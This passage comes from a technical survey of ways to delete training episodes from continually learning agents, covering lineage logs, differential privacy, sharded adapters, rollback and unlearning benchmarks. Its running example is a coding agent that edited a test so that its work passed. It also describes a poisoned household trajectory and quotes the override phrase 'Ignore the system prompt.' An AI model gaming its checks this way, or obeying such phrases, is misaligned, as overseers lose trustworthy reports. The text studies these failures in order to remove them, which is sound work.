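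To be able to rerun an update exactly, the company needs a more detailed log. The log in *Unlearning at Scale* (Abdullah X, 2025) stores 32 bytes for each small group of examples that the computer processes together, including the random seed, the learning rate, the training step number and a code for detecting corruption. A separate file lists the examples in order. The company must keep this log from the first update, because it generally can't reconstruct missing details later.

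The lineage record is a retained copy. If it stores the pair "What is the phone number of the billing contact?" and "555-0142", deleting the trajectory leaves the number on the company's disks. Replacing the text with a digital fingerprint is not enough, because there are only ten million seven-digit numbers and a computer can quickly fingerprint them all and look for a match.

Splitting the record is safer. The readable text can expire with the trajectory, while the session number and the checkpoints remain for as long as the company uses any model descended from them. Abdullah X's system similarly deletes an example's text but can keep its identifier in the training plan to mark the empty place. With a split record, an auditor on day 200 can see that session 117 went into c-001, but can't see what to test the model for unless the customer supplies the phone number again.

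### Adding noise to the update

Everything so far depends on somebody noticing a problem in time. **Differential privacy** limits the influence of every session in advance, including those that nobody notices. Let D and D′ be two sets of training sessions that differ only in that one includes session 117 and the other doesn't. Let M be the training procedure. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair, in either order, and every set O of possible models:

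Pr[M(D) is in O] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) is in O] + δ

The inequality has the same form as Gupta and colleagues' bound for deletion. ε, like their α, sets how far the two probabilities may differ, and δ is a small allowance for exceptions.

The definition limits how reliably an attacker can work out from the weights whether the company trained on session 117. The attacker's rate of correct accusations is at most e^ε times the rate of false ones, plus δ. If the rate of false accusations is 1 in 10,000 and δ is negligible, the rate of correct ones is at most about 0.03% with ε = 1 and about 30% with ε = 8, a common choice for language models. The guarantee at ε = 8 is weak, although real attacks may succeed much less often than the limit allows.

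Training reaches such a guarantee in four steps:

1. It selects sessions at random, each with the same probability.
2. It computes the gradient g for each selected session and shortens it if its length exceeds a limit C. This is called clipping:

   g_clipped = g × min(1, C / ‖g‖)

3. It adds up the clipped gradients and adds random noise to every trainable weight's entry. The noise has a standard deviation of σC.
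4. It divides the result by the expected number of sessions and updates the weights.

Clipping keeps any one session from moving the sum by more than C, and the noise hides a change of that size. An adapter helps because it has fewer trainable weights, so the total noise is smaller.

*Reward-Driven Learning under Prompt-Level Differential Privacy* (Zhao, Januszewicz and Jung, 2026) adapts this method to reinforcement learning with GRPO. It combines all of GRPO's attempts at a question into one gradient and clips that gradient once, because clipping each attempt separately would let a question with eight attempts push the weights by up to 8C. For the example company, the unit to clip would be the whole session, however many turns it has.

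Their proof also requires each question's gradient to be independent of the other questions. GRPO meets this condition when it compares attempts at the same question. A real session usually yields only one attempt, so the company might compare its score with the average for the night instead. Session 117 would then affect the gradients of the other 199 sessions, so clipping its own gradient would no longer limit its influence.

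A privacy guarantee for each session gives much weaker protection to a customer with many sessions. If C-88 appears in k sessions, ε becomes kε, and δ grows even faster. With ε = 1, five sessions raise the factor e^ε from 2.7 to 148. With ε = 8, five sessions raise it to an 18-digit number, and the guarantee gives no useful protection. To protect customers, the company has to add up the gradients from all of a customer's sessions and clip the total.

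Every update that uses a session reveals a little more about it. By the simplest calculation, three updates with ε = 1 each give a session a total ε of 3, although more careful accounting usually gives less. To keep the total fixed over more updates, the company has to add more noise. Zhao, Januszewicz and Jung kept ε at 8 and raised the noise multiplier σ from 0.484 for 50 updates, in which each question appeared 0.92 times on average, to 0.520 for 100 updates, in which it appeared 1.84 times. That increase is modest, but a company that rehearses old sessions every night for three months would repeat them far more often.

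**Later sessions.** The guarantee survives anything that people do with the trained weights, as long as they don't go back to the original data. *Differentially Private Subspace Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) calls this post-processing invariance. Suppose that training on day 1's sessions gives weights w₁ under this guarantee. The agent uses w₁ to produce the next day's sessions, and training on those gives w₂. If session 117 can affect w₂ only through w₁, then w₂ has the same guarantee with respect to session 117, and so do all later checkpoints. The 17,800 later sessions that make strict deletion impossible are therefore no obstacle here. (They need protection of their own, of course.)

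The condition is easy to break. A later session may retrieve m-0117 from the external store, or open the test file that session 117 edited, which is still in the company's code. In either case, information from session 117 enters a new trajectory without passing through the weights, and the company would have to count the later session and session 117 as one group.

The guarantee also doesn't stop the agent from learning a habit that many sessions share. Differential privacy is meant to let a model learn common patterns, which can include bad habits. If the agent edits tests in 20 sessions a night, the sessions' combined effect on the weights can stand out from the noise even though no single session has much effect.

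How much does the noise cost? Zhao, Januszewicz and Jung trained adapters for a 1.5-billion-weight model on two sets of mathematics problems and a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge, with ε = 8. The gains are in percentage points:

| Test | Accuracy before training | Gain with privacy | Gain without privacy | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 49.1% | 2.5 | 3.0 | 85% |
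| GSM8K | 70.7% | 3.6 | 4.0 | 90% |
| CommonsenseQA | 66.7% | 4.7 | 10.5 | 45% |

The high shares come from tests on which this model had little to gain. Where it could learn more, the noise removed more than half of the improvement. About half of the gain on MATH also disappears when the scorer accepts correct answers in the wrong format. But reducing ε from 8 to 1 on MATH lowered the score by at most 1.2 points, so a much stronger privacy guarantee may be practical.

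Private supervised training on worked solutions produced no measurable gain in mathematics, but it did as well as reinforcement learning on CommonsenseQA, where the target was a four-token answer. Private training might therefore suit short question-answer pairs, although it should prevent the adapter from learning a phone number that appears in only one session.

These were single questions with answers that a program could check, and the researchers leave tests of computer code to future work, so a coding agent with sessions of fifty tool calls might not keep 85% of its improvement. Batch size could also be a problem. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) says that private fine-tuning generally needs batches of about a thousand or more, while the example company has 200 sessions a night. Zhao, Januszewicz and Jung managed with about 128 questions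 per update, and the company could also collect five nights' sessions for each update. It also matters where the noise is added. *PrivTune* (2025) tested methods that add it to the text sequence instead of the gradients, and the quality of the generated text fell almost to zero.

Differential privacy conflicts with keeping a detailed lineage record. The privacy guarantee assumes that attackers don't know the random numbers used to generate the noise, and Zhao, Januszewicz and Jung warn that publishing files that contain those numbers would void the guarantee. But an exact rerun needs the random seeds, so Abdullah X's log includes them. A company can keep the seeds for a rerun, but it has to guard them as closely as the sessions themselves, and an auditor who receives them can subtract the noise.

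## Keeping experience in weights that can be removed

Differential privacy limits how much one session can add to the weights, but it doesn't remove anything later. *Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2019) rejects it as a way to honour deletion requests, because a model that learns anything from its data has to let each record have some influence. The paper instead proposes controlling where that influence goes. If a record can affect only one known part of the weights, a company can remove its influence by discarding that part and retraining it without the record.

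### Sharded training

Their method is called SISA, short for sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated. They designed it for classifiers, which assign a label to an item:

1. Split the training data into S shards, with each record in only one shard.
2. Train a separate model on each shard, and exchange nothing between the models.
3. Divide each shard into slices. Train on slice 1 and save a checkpoint, continue on slices 1 and 2 and save another, and so on.
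4. To label a new item, run all S models and take a majority vote.

To delete a record in slice 4 of a shard, the company restores the shard's checkpoint from after slice 3 and retrains from there without the record. The other shards' models were not trained on the record, so they don't need retraining. Sharding saves much more work than slicing because shards are independent, while each slice builds on all the earlier ones. For a single request, S shards cut retraining by a factor of S, while slicing cuts it by a factor of at most 1.5 on average.

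The advantage shrinks as requests accumulate. If a company has N records and handles K randomly placed requests together, it can expect to retrain on this many records:

N × (1 − (1 − 1/S)^K) − K

If 18,200 sessions are split evenly into 13 shards, a request to delete one session means retraining on the other 1,399 in its shard. Five requests would mean retraining on about a third of the data. The 36 late requests in the waiting-period example would mean retraining on 94%, so sharding would save the company almost nothing. Bourtoule and colleagues likewise found a speed-up only while there were fewer than three requests per shard.

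In tests with 20 shards of 50 slices each, SISA made deletion 4.63 times as fast as full retraining on shopping records and 2.45 times as fast on photographs of house numbers, with less than two percentage points of accuracy lost. On ImageNet, a much harder set of photographs with 1,000 labels, deletion was only 1.36 times as fast and accuracy fell by 19.45 points, because each model had too few examples of each label. Starting from a model already trained on public data greatly reduced the loss of accuracy. With ten shards, the loss on another image set was then about four points by the strictest measure. An agent company also starts from a trained language model and needs to shard only its own sessions.

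Bourtoule and colleagues also considered replacing the vote with a controller that learns which model to trust on each item. The gain was modest, and the controller would also have learned from the data, so deleting data could require retraining the controller. Later designs have the same problem whenever a company computes something from all the parts together.

### From voting models to adapters

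Few people would run SISA unchanged on a large language model. *Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) calls such designs rarely practical, because they need special training pipelines and far more storage. *DP2Unlearning* (2025) notes that every answer requires running all the separately trained models. *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025) notes that the method doesn't work on a model that has already been trained in the ordinary way. Adapters avoid most of these problems because they share one base model.

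Basu Roy Chowdhury, Choromanski and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Scalable Exact Machine Unlearning Using Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning*, apply slicing inside a single model. They train the LoRA weights of the last layer on slice 1, freeze them, train those of the layer before it on slices 1 and 2, and so on. To delete a record from slice 3, the operator switches off the LoRA weights for slice 3 and every later slice. The model stays in service but loses some of what it learned. To limit that loss, Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues train several copies with the slices in different orders, and after a deletion they use the copy that loses least. Deleting a record in slice 5 of 13 means switching off nine slices in the original order, but only one in a copy that puts slice 5 last.

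Kuo, Setlur and colleagues (2025), in *Exact Unlearning of Finetuning Data via Model Merging at Scale*, instead add the parts together. They fine-tune the base weights W₀ separately for each of T users, which gives each user u a set of changes Δ_u, and keep only the total:

W = W₀ + Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δ_T

To delete a user's influence from the weights, a company would train on that user's data again, reproduce the weight change Δ_u exactly and subtract it. This requires the same software, hardware and random seeds as before, as well as the data that the user wants deleted, so the company would have to subtract Δ_u before erasing the records. The 90-day rule sets a deadline for this, as it does for retraining.

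Simple merging gets worse as the number of users grows. If 500 users all teach a model the same habit, adding their changes makes the shift 500 times too large. Averaging corrects that, but reduces whatever only one user taught to 1/500 of its strength. Kuo and colleagues' remedy, SIFT-Masks, assigns every weight a random sign before training starts. A user's training may move a weight only in the direction of its sign. A mask with one bit per weight records which weights that user's training moved, and when the user returns, the system applies the merged changes only to those weights.

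The signs don't depend on anyone's data, and each mask depends only on one user's, so deleting a user leaves the other masks valid. TIES-merging, a rival method, sets each sign by a vote across all the models. Removing one user can change the vote, so the operator has to retrain everyone's model. Kuo and colleagues make a similar objection to Adapter Partition and Aggregation, which *DP2Unlearning* describes as retraining only the affected adapters. They object that the method uses the data to decide how to group the adapters, so one deletion can change the groups.

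On a set of tweets from 500 users, SIFT-Masks matched the accuracy of a single model trained on everyone's data. Deleting all the users one by one took about 250 times less computation than retraining on the remaining users each time. The masks and merged weights take up about as much space as 17 full models, compared with 500 if each user's model were kept separately. But the task was to sort tweets into two classes, and none of the models had more than 1.5 billion weights, so it is hard to predict how well the method would work for a coding agent.

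### What separate parts cost

An agent with separate adapters also has to decide which ones to use. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Mixture of Latent Memories for Self-Evolving Agents*, train a new group of adapters, called experts, for each domain and never change the older groups or the base model. Each group has a small network trained to reconstruct the base model's internal representation of prompts from that domain. When a prompt arrives, the system picks the group whose network best reconstructs the prompt's representation. If every network reconstructs it poorly, the system uses the base model alone. A router inside the chosen group then weights the experts, whose output influences the rest of the answer.

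They trained a 4-billion-weight model on mathematics, then science, then code. These are the accuracies (%) at the end:

| Method | Mathematics | Science | Code | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, no further training | 30.4 | 88.2 | 72.0 | 63.5 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning of all weights | 12.8 | 27.2 | 63.2 | 34.4 |
| One group of experts shared by all domains | 25.8 | 59.8 | 69.8 | 51.8 |
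| Separate groups | 59.2 | 88.4 | 74.2 | 73.9 |

Separation prevented forgetting, although nearly all of the improvement over the base model came from mathematics. Yu and colleagues didn't test deletion. If an operator deleted the mathematics group, the other groups' weights wouldn't change. Mathematics questions would mostly go to the base model, so accuracy on them should fall back to about 30%.

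The design also prevents transfer, so training on one domain had no effect on accuracy in the next. Here that was an advantage, because ordinary fine-tuning on one domain made the model worse at the others. When the parts have more in common, separating them loses useful transfer. For example, OpenClaw-RL adapted to its three simulated users faster when they shared a model. A company's customers are probably more like those users than like three school subjects.

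### Thirteen weekly adapters

Suppose that the example company stops updating its base model. At the end of each week it trains one adapter on that week's 1,400 sessions, and after 13 weeks it has 13 adapters. As before, the numbers are an illustration. The prompts of week 5 look much like those of week 6, so the company can't select adapters as Yu and colleagues do. It runs all of them together, scaled down if their sum overshoots:

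W′ = W + B₁A₁ + B₂A₂ + … + B₁₃A₁₃

Merging the adapters would save little space. At rank 8, each adapter for an 8-billion-weight model has about 24 million weights, so all 13 add about 4% to the model's weight count.

Now a customer asks the company to delete session 6,000, which took place in week 5. How much it must discard depends on how it made the adapters, and on whether it accepts later sessions as they happened:

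| How the company made the adapters | Later sessions accepted as they happened | All influence removed |
|---|---|---|
| Trained separately, on sessions run with the base model alone | Week 5 (7.7%) | Week 5 (7.7%) |
| Trained separately, on sessions run with the earlier adapters active | Week 5 (7.7%) | Weeks 5 to 13 (69%) |
| Each trained on top of the earlier ones | Weeks 5 to 13 (69%) | Weeks 5 to 13 (69%) |

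In the best case, the company discards one adapter and trains a replacement on the week's other 1,399 sessions. Those sessions are safe to use because no adapter learned from session 6,000 until the week was over.

The middle row describes what most companies would do, since an agent that learns is useful only if it works with what it has learned. SISA keeps the training runs apart, but it assumes that the data existed before training. An agent's later episodes depend on its earlier ones, so a deleted session can still influence later adapters. Reordering the slices doesn't help. A copy that trains on week 5 last still trains on sessions from weeks 6 to 13, which the agent produced with week 5's adapter active. Session 117 is from week 1, so removing all its influence would mean discarding all 13 adapters.

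The company could move into the first row by sending some sessions to the base model alone and training only on those. This would work, but the customers in those sessions would get a worse agent, and the training data wouldn't show how the improved agent fails.

Weekly adapters make expired sessions easy to remove. The company deletes week 1's adapter on day 91, week 2's on day 98, and so on. Each adapter must be deleted when its oldest session expires, so the sessions from day 7 are lost when they are only 84 days old. Later adapters still keep what they learned indirectly from week 1, because its adapter influenced the sessions they were trained on.

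Dividing the data by week works poorly for deletion requests. If C-88 had a session every week, a request to delete them all would affect all 13 adapters. With an adapter for each customer, the company could delete just one. C-88's adapter would be active only in C-88's sessions, so those sessions could still influence one another through the weights but not other customers' sessions, though shared notes or code could still carry something across. The drawback is the one Bourtoule and colleagues found with small shards, because most customers would supply too few sessions to train a good adapter. A company with a few large customers could divide the data by customer and then by month, which would let it discard adapters by customer or by age.

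### Going back to a checkpoint

Rollback means restoring a checkpoint saved before the unwanted episode. The simplest version discards everything the model has learned since then. Abdullah X keeps the later learning by replaying the logged updates from that checkpoint, replacing each deleted example with a dummy that contributes nothing to training.

He tested this on three models of up to 2.8 billion weights. The result matched a separate reference run bit for bit, including the running averages that the training algorithm keeps alongside the weights. This is unusually strong evidence that a deletion procedure worked, though each test ran on a single graphics processor. Like any replay, the procedure would remove session 117 but not its influence on later sessions.

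Replay is only cheap if the deleted examples came late in training. With m deleted examples at random positions in one pass through the data, and a checkpoint in the ideal place, the expected share of training to repeat is about:

m / (m + 1)

On average, deleting one example requires replaying half the training, and deleting 36 requires replaying 97% of it. When Abdullah X deleted a random 5% of the largest model's training examples, the replay took 3,136 seconds, compared with 3,183 for the original training.

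The checkpoints take up far more space than the log. For that model, the log needed 4.1 megabytes and the starting checkpoint 11.1 gigabytes, so 90 nightly checkpoints would fill at least a terabyte. In a single chain of nightly updates, every checkpoint after the first update also contains what the model learned from day 1. If the 90-day rule applied to checkpoints, the company would have to discard all of them except the starting model on day 91.

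### How parts become inseparable

An adapter is removable only as long as nothing else has absorbed what it learned. A lineage record can reveal when that has happened, if it covers adapters as well as sessions. Here is an invented entry for week 6:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Adapter | a-06 |
| Sessions used | 7,001 to 8,400 |
| Base model | b-0 |
| Adapters active in those sessions | a-01 to a-05 |
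| Other models used as teachers | none |
| Copies | production; backup from day 42 |

Engineers often merge an adapter permanently into the base weights, because the merged model runs slightly faster. If the company merges a-05, the record shows a new base model, b-1, made from b-0 and a-05. Deleting the file a-05 then doesn't change the agent. If the company still has the file and hasn't trained b-1 further, it can subtract the adapter from b-1, leaving only small rounding errors. But any adapter trained on b-1 learned to work with week 5's changes, so the company also has to retrain every adapter that lists b-1 as its base.

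**Rewards earned with an adapter.** Suppose the company later improves the base model by reinforcement learning, with the adapters switched on but frozen. Only the base weights change, but a-05 helped produce some of the actions that earned rewards, and the update makes the base model more likely to take those actions even without a-05. TMEM's reinforcement-learning phase trains base weights on episodes in this way. The record of the update lists sessions in which a-05 was active, so to remove a-05's influence, the company also has to restore the base model from before that update.

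**Distillation.** After some months the company might replace 13 adapters with one by training a new adapter to imitate the agent with all 13 active. If it used freshly written prompts with no customer data, the "Sessions used" field would be empty, and only the list of teachers would show that a-05 contributed. Filtering the training text isn't a reliable remedy, because the old and new adapters share a base model and subliminal learning could still pass on a trait. RPMem, from Zhao and colleagues, blends sessions from the start, so it has no separate part to discard.

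**Copies.** The company can delete a-05 from production and still have it in a backup or a checkpoint kept in case an update goes wrong. Abdullah X warns that his method doesn't cover backups, caches or other checkpoints. The record should list each copy with its own deletion date. For session 6,000, the company can keep its copy from the end of week 4, which it may need for retraining, but it has to delete the copies from week 5 onwards that include a-05. Otherwise, an engineer who rolls back a faulty update in week 14 could accidentally restore the deleted session's influence.

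### The case for modular memory

In a position paper that grew out of an October 2025 computer science seminar at Dagstuhl, Germany, Dorovatas and colleagues argue that agents should have separate modules for different kinds of memory. A working memory would hold what the agent needs for the current task, and a long-term memory would store facts and experiences between tasks. A core model would supply general skills, and the system would update it only occasionally, using what the long-term memory had accumulated.

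Their argument for modules is about learning rather than deletion. An agent that keeps everything as text has to process ever longer inputs, and its frozen model can't adapt when its work changes fundamentally. But frequent training makes a model forget and can destabilize it. With modules, the agent can use a new experience immediately from long-term memory, while the core model changes slowly. They report no experiments on the complete design.

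The design would still help with retention. Dorovatas and colleagues rate selective forgetting as easy for memories in separate slots and difficult for memories spread through a network. If the core model learns only occasionally, most experiences stay in slots for their first weeks, where they can expire or be deleted. This gives the company a waiting period before experiences enter the core model, and the agent can use what it has learned in the meantime.

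The problem arises during what they call consolidation, when the system distils long-term memories into the core model. They write that the stored episodes can then be "compressed or eventually evicted". This is the wrong order for a retention rule, because the company would delete the readable record and keep its effect in the part of the system that is hardest to change. They hope consolidation will teach the core model general skills rather than memorized details. If it does, phone numbers may stay out, but a habit such as editing tests could enter as a skill.

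A company could adopt most of this design but consolidate experience into an adapter with an expiry date instead of the core model. Dorovatas and colleagues doubt that adapters are enough for continual learning, because they are hard to merge and low-rank updates can make forgetting worse. The company would also have to reteach the agent its useful skills from newer episodes every few months, as each adapter expired.

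## Removing an episode after training, and testing the removal

Removable adapters and logged updates help a company only if it set them up before the episode arrived. The example company trained session 117 into a single chain of nightly updates, and customer C-88 asks for deletion on day 60. If the company doesn't want to retrain, it can try unlearning, which is usually a short round of further training that should bring the model close to the retrained reference.

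The methods below train on the episode they are supposed to remove, so the company has to finish the removal before the retention job deletes the trajectory on day 91, just as it would for retraining.

### Training in reverse

Ordinary training lowers the loss on an example. **Gradient ascent** raises it, which makes the unwanted answer less probable. On its own this damages much else in the model, so engineers usually combine it with ordinary training on data the model should keep:

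L = −L_forget + β L_retain

L_forget is the average loss on the data to remove, L_retain is the loss on the data to keep, and β sets the weight of L_retain. L_forget is a problem because it has no upper limit. The loss on an answer with probability p is −log p, which keeps growing as p approaches zero, so training keeps lowering p long after the answer has become practically impossible.

**Negative preference optimization** (NPO) weakens the push as it succeeds. Let ρ be the probability of the unwanted answer divided by its probability under the original model. In one common version, the push on each example has the weight:

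w = 2ρ^a / (1 + ρ^a)

The weight starts at 1, as in gradient ascent, and falls slowly towards zero as the answer becomes less probable. With a = 0.1, the setting used in *Can Agents Truly Forget?* (Lin, Xu and colleagues, 2026), the weight is still 0.67 when the answer is a thousand times less probable than before, and 0.18 when it is ten billion times less probable.

### Removing a whole trajectory

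Gradient ascent and NPO work on questions and answers, so they are better suited to removing a fact, such as a phone number, than a habit. In *Trajectory Unlearning on LLM-based Agents*, Shi and Wang (2026) try to remove an agent's learned behavior. In their example, a household agent trains on a poisoned trajectory in which it puts an alarm clock on a desk, as asked, but runs a microwave on the way as part of a hidden theft. The task succeeds, so training rewards the whole sequence. The developers can't just forbid microwaves, because the agent needs them for other tasks. Session 117 poses the same difficulty, because developers sometimes want a test changed.

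Their method, GiRPO, extends GRPO, the algorithm that compares several attempts at one task. For each task with a trajectory to forget, it works like this:

1. The current agent makes G new attempts at the task, and each gets its normal reward. The system discards any attempt that repeats the unwanted trajectory exactly.
2. The system adds the unwanted trajectory to the group, as if the agent had just produced it.
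3. It gives that trajectory a reward r_f that is lower than the worst real attempt's by a fixed amount δ.
4. It computes the mean μ and standard deviation σ from the real attempts alone, and uses them for the real attempts' advantages.
5. It scores the unwanted trajectory against the same μ and σ, but never lets its advantage fall below −λ:

   A_f = max((r_f − μ) / (σ + ε), −λ)

6. It trains on the whole group, with a penalty for drifting away from the original model on other tasks.

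In step 5, ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Shi and Wang justify steps 4 and 5 with a toy case in which four real attempts each earn 10 and the unwanted trajectory gets 9.9, with λ = 0.1:

| Method | Advantage of each real attempt | Advantage of the unwanted trajectory |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO without the unwanted trajectory | 0 | (absent) |
| GRPO with it in the group | +0.5 | −2.0 |
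| GiRPO | 0 | −0.1 |

The four real attempts are equally good, so the agent has nothing to learn from comparing them. Ordinary GRPO would still reinforce all four, because adding the unwanted trajectory's reward of 9.9 lowers the mean to 9.98 and produces a standard deviation of 0.04. Making δ smaller doesn't help, because the standard deviation shrinks with it, and with G equal attempts the advantages are always 1/√G and −√G. Keeping the unwanted trajectory out of the statistics solves this, but σ is then zero, so that trajectory's advantage would be −0.1 divided by ε, an enormous number. The limit of −λ keeps it from dominating the update.

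They tested GiRPO on ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks, with a 3-billion-weight model. In one experiment they removed a trajectory for each of the 650 tasks that involve cleaning an object and putting it somewhere. They then let the agent try each task five times and counted how often it repeated the removed sequence of actions exactly. A second language model judged how similar the strategies were. All figures are percentages:

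| Method | Success on cleaning tasks | Exact repetition | Judged similarity | Success on other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before removal | 91.5 | 33.9 | 83.0 | 87.3 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.9 | 0.2 | 13.4 | 76.6 |
| NPO | 1.2 | 0.5 | 13.6 | 85.6 |
| GRPO on other tasks, no removal | 92.2 | 23.4 | 83.0 | 90.6 |
| NPO plus GRPO | 82.5 | 12.2 | 67.4 | 89.0 |
| GiRPO | 88.4 | 1.4 | 60.5 | 88.5 |

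On WebShop, a simulated online shop, GiRPO cut exact repetition in a larger model from 19.4% to 3.9%, while success rose from 68.1% to 76.2%.

The collapse under gradient ascent and NPO was partly due to the training data. The examples of behaviour to keep came from other kinds of task, so the training data didn't show the agent another way to clean an object. When Shi and Wang added alternative trajectories for the cleaning tasks to NPO's training data, success on those tasks was 87.9% and exact repetition was 12.0%, though success on one other kind of task, cooling objects, fell by 20 points. GiRPO training produces such alternatives automatically, because the agent keeps attempting the tasks whose trajectories are being removed.

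### What 1.4% and 60.5% mean together

After GiRPO, the agent almost never repeats a removed trajectory exactly, but its strategy remains fairly similar. Shi and Wang print two runs that show how easily this can happen. In one, the agent goes to the dresser, takes the alarm clock, goes to the desk and puts the clock down. In the other, it opens an empty drawer before taking the same four actions, which is enough to prevent an exact match. The labels conflict about which run came after the removal.

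Exact repetition is therefore a weak test of removal. It fell by 10.5 points even when the agent only trained on other tasks. The contrast is sharper in a second experiment, which removed trajectories for 100 randomly chosen tasks and so is closer to a set of deletion requests. GiRPO lowered judged similarity from 75.4% to 70.4%, while ordinary training on other tasks lowered it to 71.4%.

This may not matter for a household task, since there are few sensible ways to clean a cup and the agent is supposed to go on cleaning cups. In session 117, the problem is the strategy of editing the test. An agent that lists the files in a folder before it edits the test would score zero on exact match but still have the bad habit. The company therefore needs to count test edits, whatever other steps the agent takes. The experiments don't report such a count for a harmful step like running the microwave.

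Shi and Wang compare the agent with an earlier version of itself, allowing for variation between runs of the same model, rather than with an agent retrained without the trajectory. This shows how much the agent changed, but not how it would behave if it had never trained on the trajectory. Such an agent might still find the same short route a fifth of the time. If so, 1.4% would be too low, and avoiding the route so conspicuously could reveal what the company had removed.

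Of the 650 removed trajectories, 595 had completed their task and 55 had failed. After GiRPO, the agent never repeated a failed trajectory in five tries, but it still repeated an average of nine completed ones. Success fell from 100% to 92.9% on the tasks with completed trajectories and rose from 0% to 40% on the others. Some of that change would be expected without the removal, because the groups were split by the result of a single recorded attempt, and a second attempt would sometimes go differently anyway. Still, it makes sense that rewarded behaviour is harder to remove, which matters for session 117 because the scoring procedure recorded it as a success.

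### Fixing the score first

Suppose the company applies GiRPO to session 117. It restores the billing code as it was on day 1 and lets the agent try the repair four times. Suppose two attempts edit the test and two fail honestly. The old scoring procedure gives rewards of 1, 1, 0 and 0, so the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1. The recording of session 117 gets −0.1. The update would discourage the one old instance of the cheat and encourage each of the two new ones ten times as strongly.

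The company therefore has to correct the scoring procedure first, so that an unauthorized test edit counts as a failure. If one of the four new attempts then finds the real bug, it gets an advantage of +1.73 and the others get −0.58 each. Most of the pressure against the habit now comes from the corrected score, with a little more from the injected recording.

The company could instead leave the weights alone and tell the agent in its prompt not to repeat session 117. Shi and Wang adapted an existing method of this kind, which puts each unwanted trajectory into the instructions for its task. Exact repetition on the cleaning tasks fell only from 33.9% to 29.4%, and a user could undo part of that drop by writing "Ignore the system prompt." When they put 50 trajectories into one prompt, repetition across all task types fell from 22.8% to 9.2%, but success fell from 88.1% to 76.6%. A more basic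 problem for a retention rule is that the company would have to keep the trajectory to tell the agent not to repeat it.

### How the store and the weights refill each other

The example company has to clean two copies of its past, one in the store and one in the agent's weights. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Unlearning*, point out that each copy can restore the other, which they call backflow. If the company cleans only the store, the agent may produce the phone number from its weights and save it in a new note. If the company cleans only the weights, an old note can bring the number into a later session, and the next nightly update can then train it back into the weights.

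Their system cleans the store first and then the weights, so that nothing retrieved during the second stage contains the removed data:

1. It puts the identifiers of the unwanted records on a blocklist, which the software checks at every retrieval.
2. It follows links from those records to everything the agent derived from them, such as summaries. It deletes items that have no other source and keeps those that do, marking reflections as outdated.
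3. It deletes the records and their entries in the search index.
4. It trains the weights.

The last step uses a different target from gradient ascent. The system pushes the model's answers about removed data towards those of a network with random weights, which has no idea what comes next:

L = L_retain + λ_F T² KL(p ‖ p_random)

KL measures how far the model's predictions p are from the random network's, T is a temperature that flattens both sets of predictions, and λ_F sets how strong the forgetting is. Wang, Wang and colleagues want the model to be uncertain rather than confidently wrong.

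This design has two gaps that an operator should close. A summary that draws on session 117 and other sessions survives step 2 and may contain the phone number. A blocklist of identifiers won't block a new note that has the same digits under a new identifier. The operator should also search for the digits themselves and rewrite any shared summary from its remaining sources. Step 4 still needs the session as training data, so the operator has to move a copy somewhere the agent can't search and delete it after the tests.

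The experiments used multiple-choice medical exam questions and an 8-billion-weight model with an external memory. After the removal of 100 questions, accuracy on them fell from 89.3% to 73.0%, while accuracy on unseen questions rose from 91.0% to 92.5%. A model that had never trained on the 100 questions should answer them about as well as other unseen ones, so the method seems to have lowered accuracy on them too far. Before the removal, the model did no better on the 100 questions than on unseen ones, so by this measure it had hardly memorized them.

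Other tests support the case for cleaning both the store and the weights. In a trial of the store alone, the agent retrieved the targeted items every time before deletion and never afterwards. **Membership inference** tests whether an attacker can tell training examples from other examples, and a score of 0.5 means the attacker is guessing. The score was 0.637 before removal, 0.621 after cleaning only the store, 0.583 after cleaning only the weights and 0.552 after cleaning both.

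### AUBench

Lin and colleagues built a benchmark, AUBench, to test removal in a whole agent. It covers three channels through which an agent can obtain a fact: its weights, its persistent memory and its tool calls. The facts come from TOFU, a standard set of 4,000 questions and answers about 200 invented authors. The researchers fine-tuned two 8-billion-weight models on the full set, then removed ten authors, or 200 questions, from the weights using GD, KL and NPO. GD combines gradient ascent on the data to be removed with ordinary training on the retained data, weighted equally. KL replaces that ordinary training with a penalty for changing the model's predictions on the retained data.

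They tested each result with the weights alone, with notes from Mem0, with a search tool over a fixed set of local pages, and with both the notes and the search tool. Each cell below gives two F1 scores, which measure word overlap with the correct answer. The first is for the removed authors and should be low, and the second is for the retained authors and should be high.

| Model and method | Weights only | With memory | With search | With both |
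|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, before removal | 49.8 / 50.2 | not tested | not tested | not tested |
| Llama, GD | 43.5 / 48.7 | 44.7 / 69.7 | 16.4 / 24.8 | 18.8 / 26.1 |
| Llama, KL | 47.9 / 50.4 | 45.9 / 71.2 | 16.9 / 24.8 | 19.1 / 28.5 |
| Llama, NPO | 27.0 / 34.4 | 32.1 / 46.9 | 14.5 / 15.2 | 15.8 / 23.3 |
| Qwen, before removal | 43.6 / 43.4 | not tested | not tested | not tested |
| Qwen, GD | 20.9 / 32.0 | 22.0 / 52.6 | 4.1 / 5.3 | 14.5 / 45.3 |
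| Qwen, KL | 16.8 / 19.1 | 30.1 / 48.8 | 14.9 / 18.7 | 36.9 / 63.0 |
| Qwen, NPO | 21.9 / 24.7 | 27.5 / 51.6 | 10.7 / 15.1 | 18.3 / 52.8 |

Testing the weights alone can rank removal methods incorrectly. In Qwen, KL appears to be the most thorough method when the model is tested by itself, scoring 16.8 on the removed authors, but the complete agent built on it scores 36.9, the highest of the three.

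Lin and colleagues say that memory gave the agent the removed facts back, but they also write in a caption that neither the memory nor the search pages ever contained the removed authors. These statements can't both be true. If the memory held the facts, the higher scores show that it undid the removal. If it didn't, the notes may only have helped the model write answers in the right style, which raises word overlap.

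The low scores with search aren't evidence of forgetting either, because the agents did just as badly on authors they were supposed to know. With GD, Qwen returned an empty answer to 58% of the questions about removed authors. Nobody ran the original models with memory or search, so the table can't show whether unlearning damaged their use of tools or they were already poor at it.

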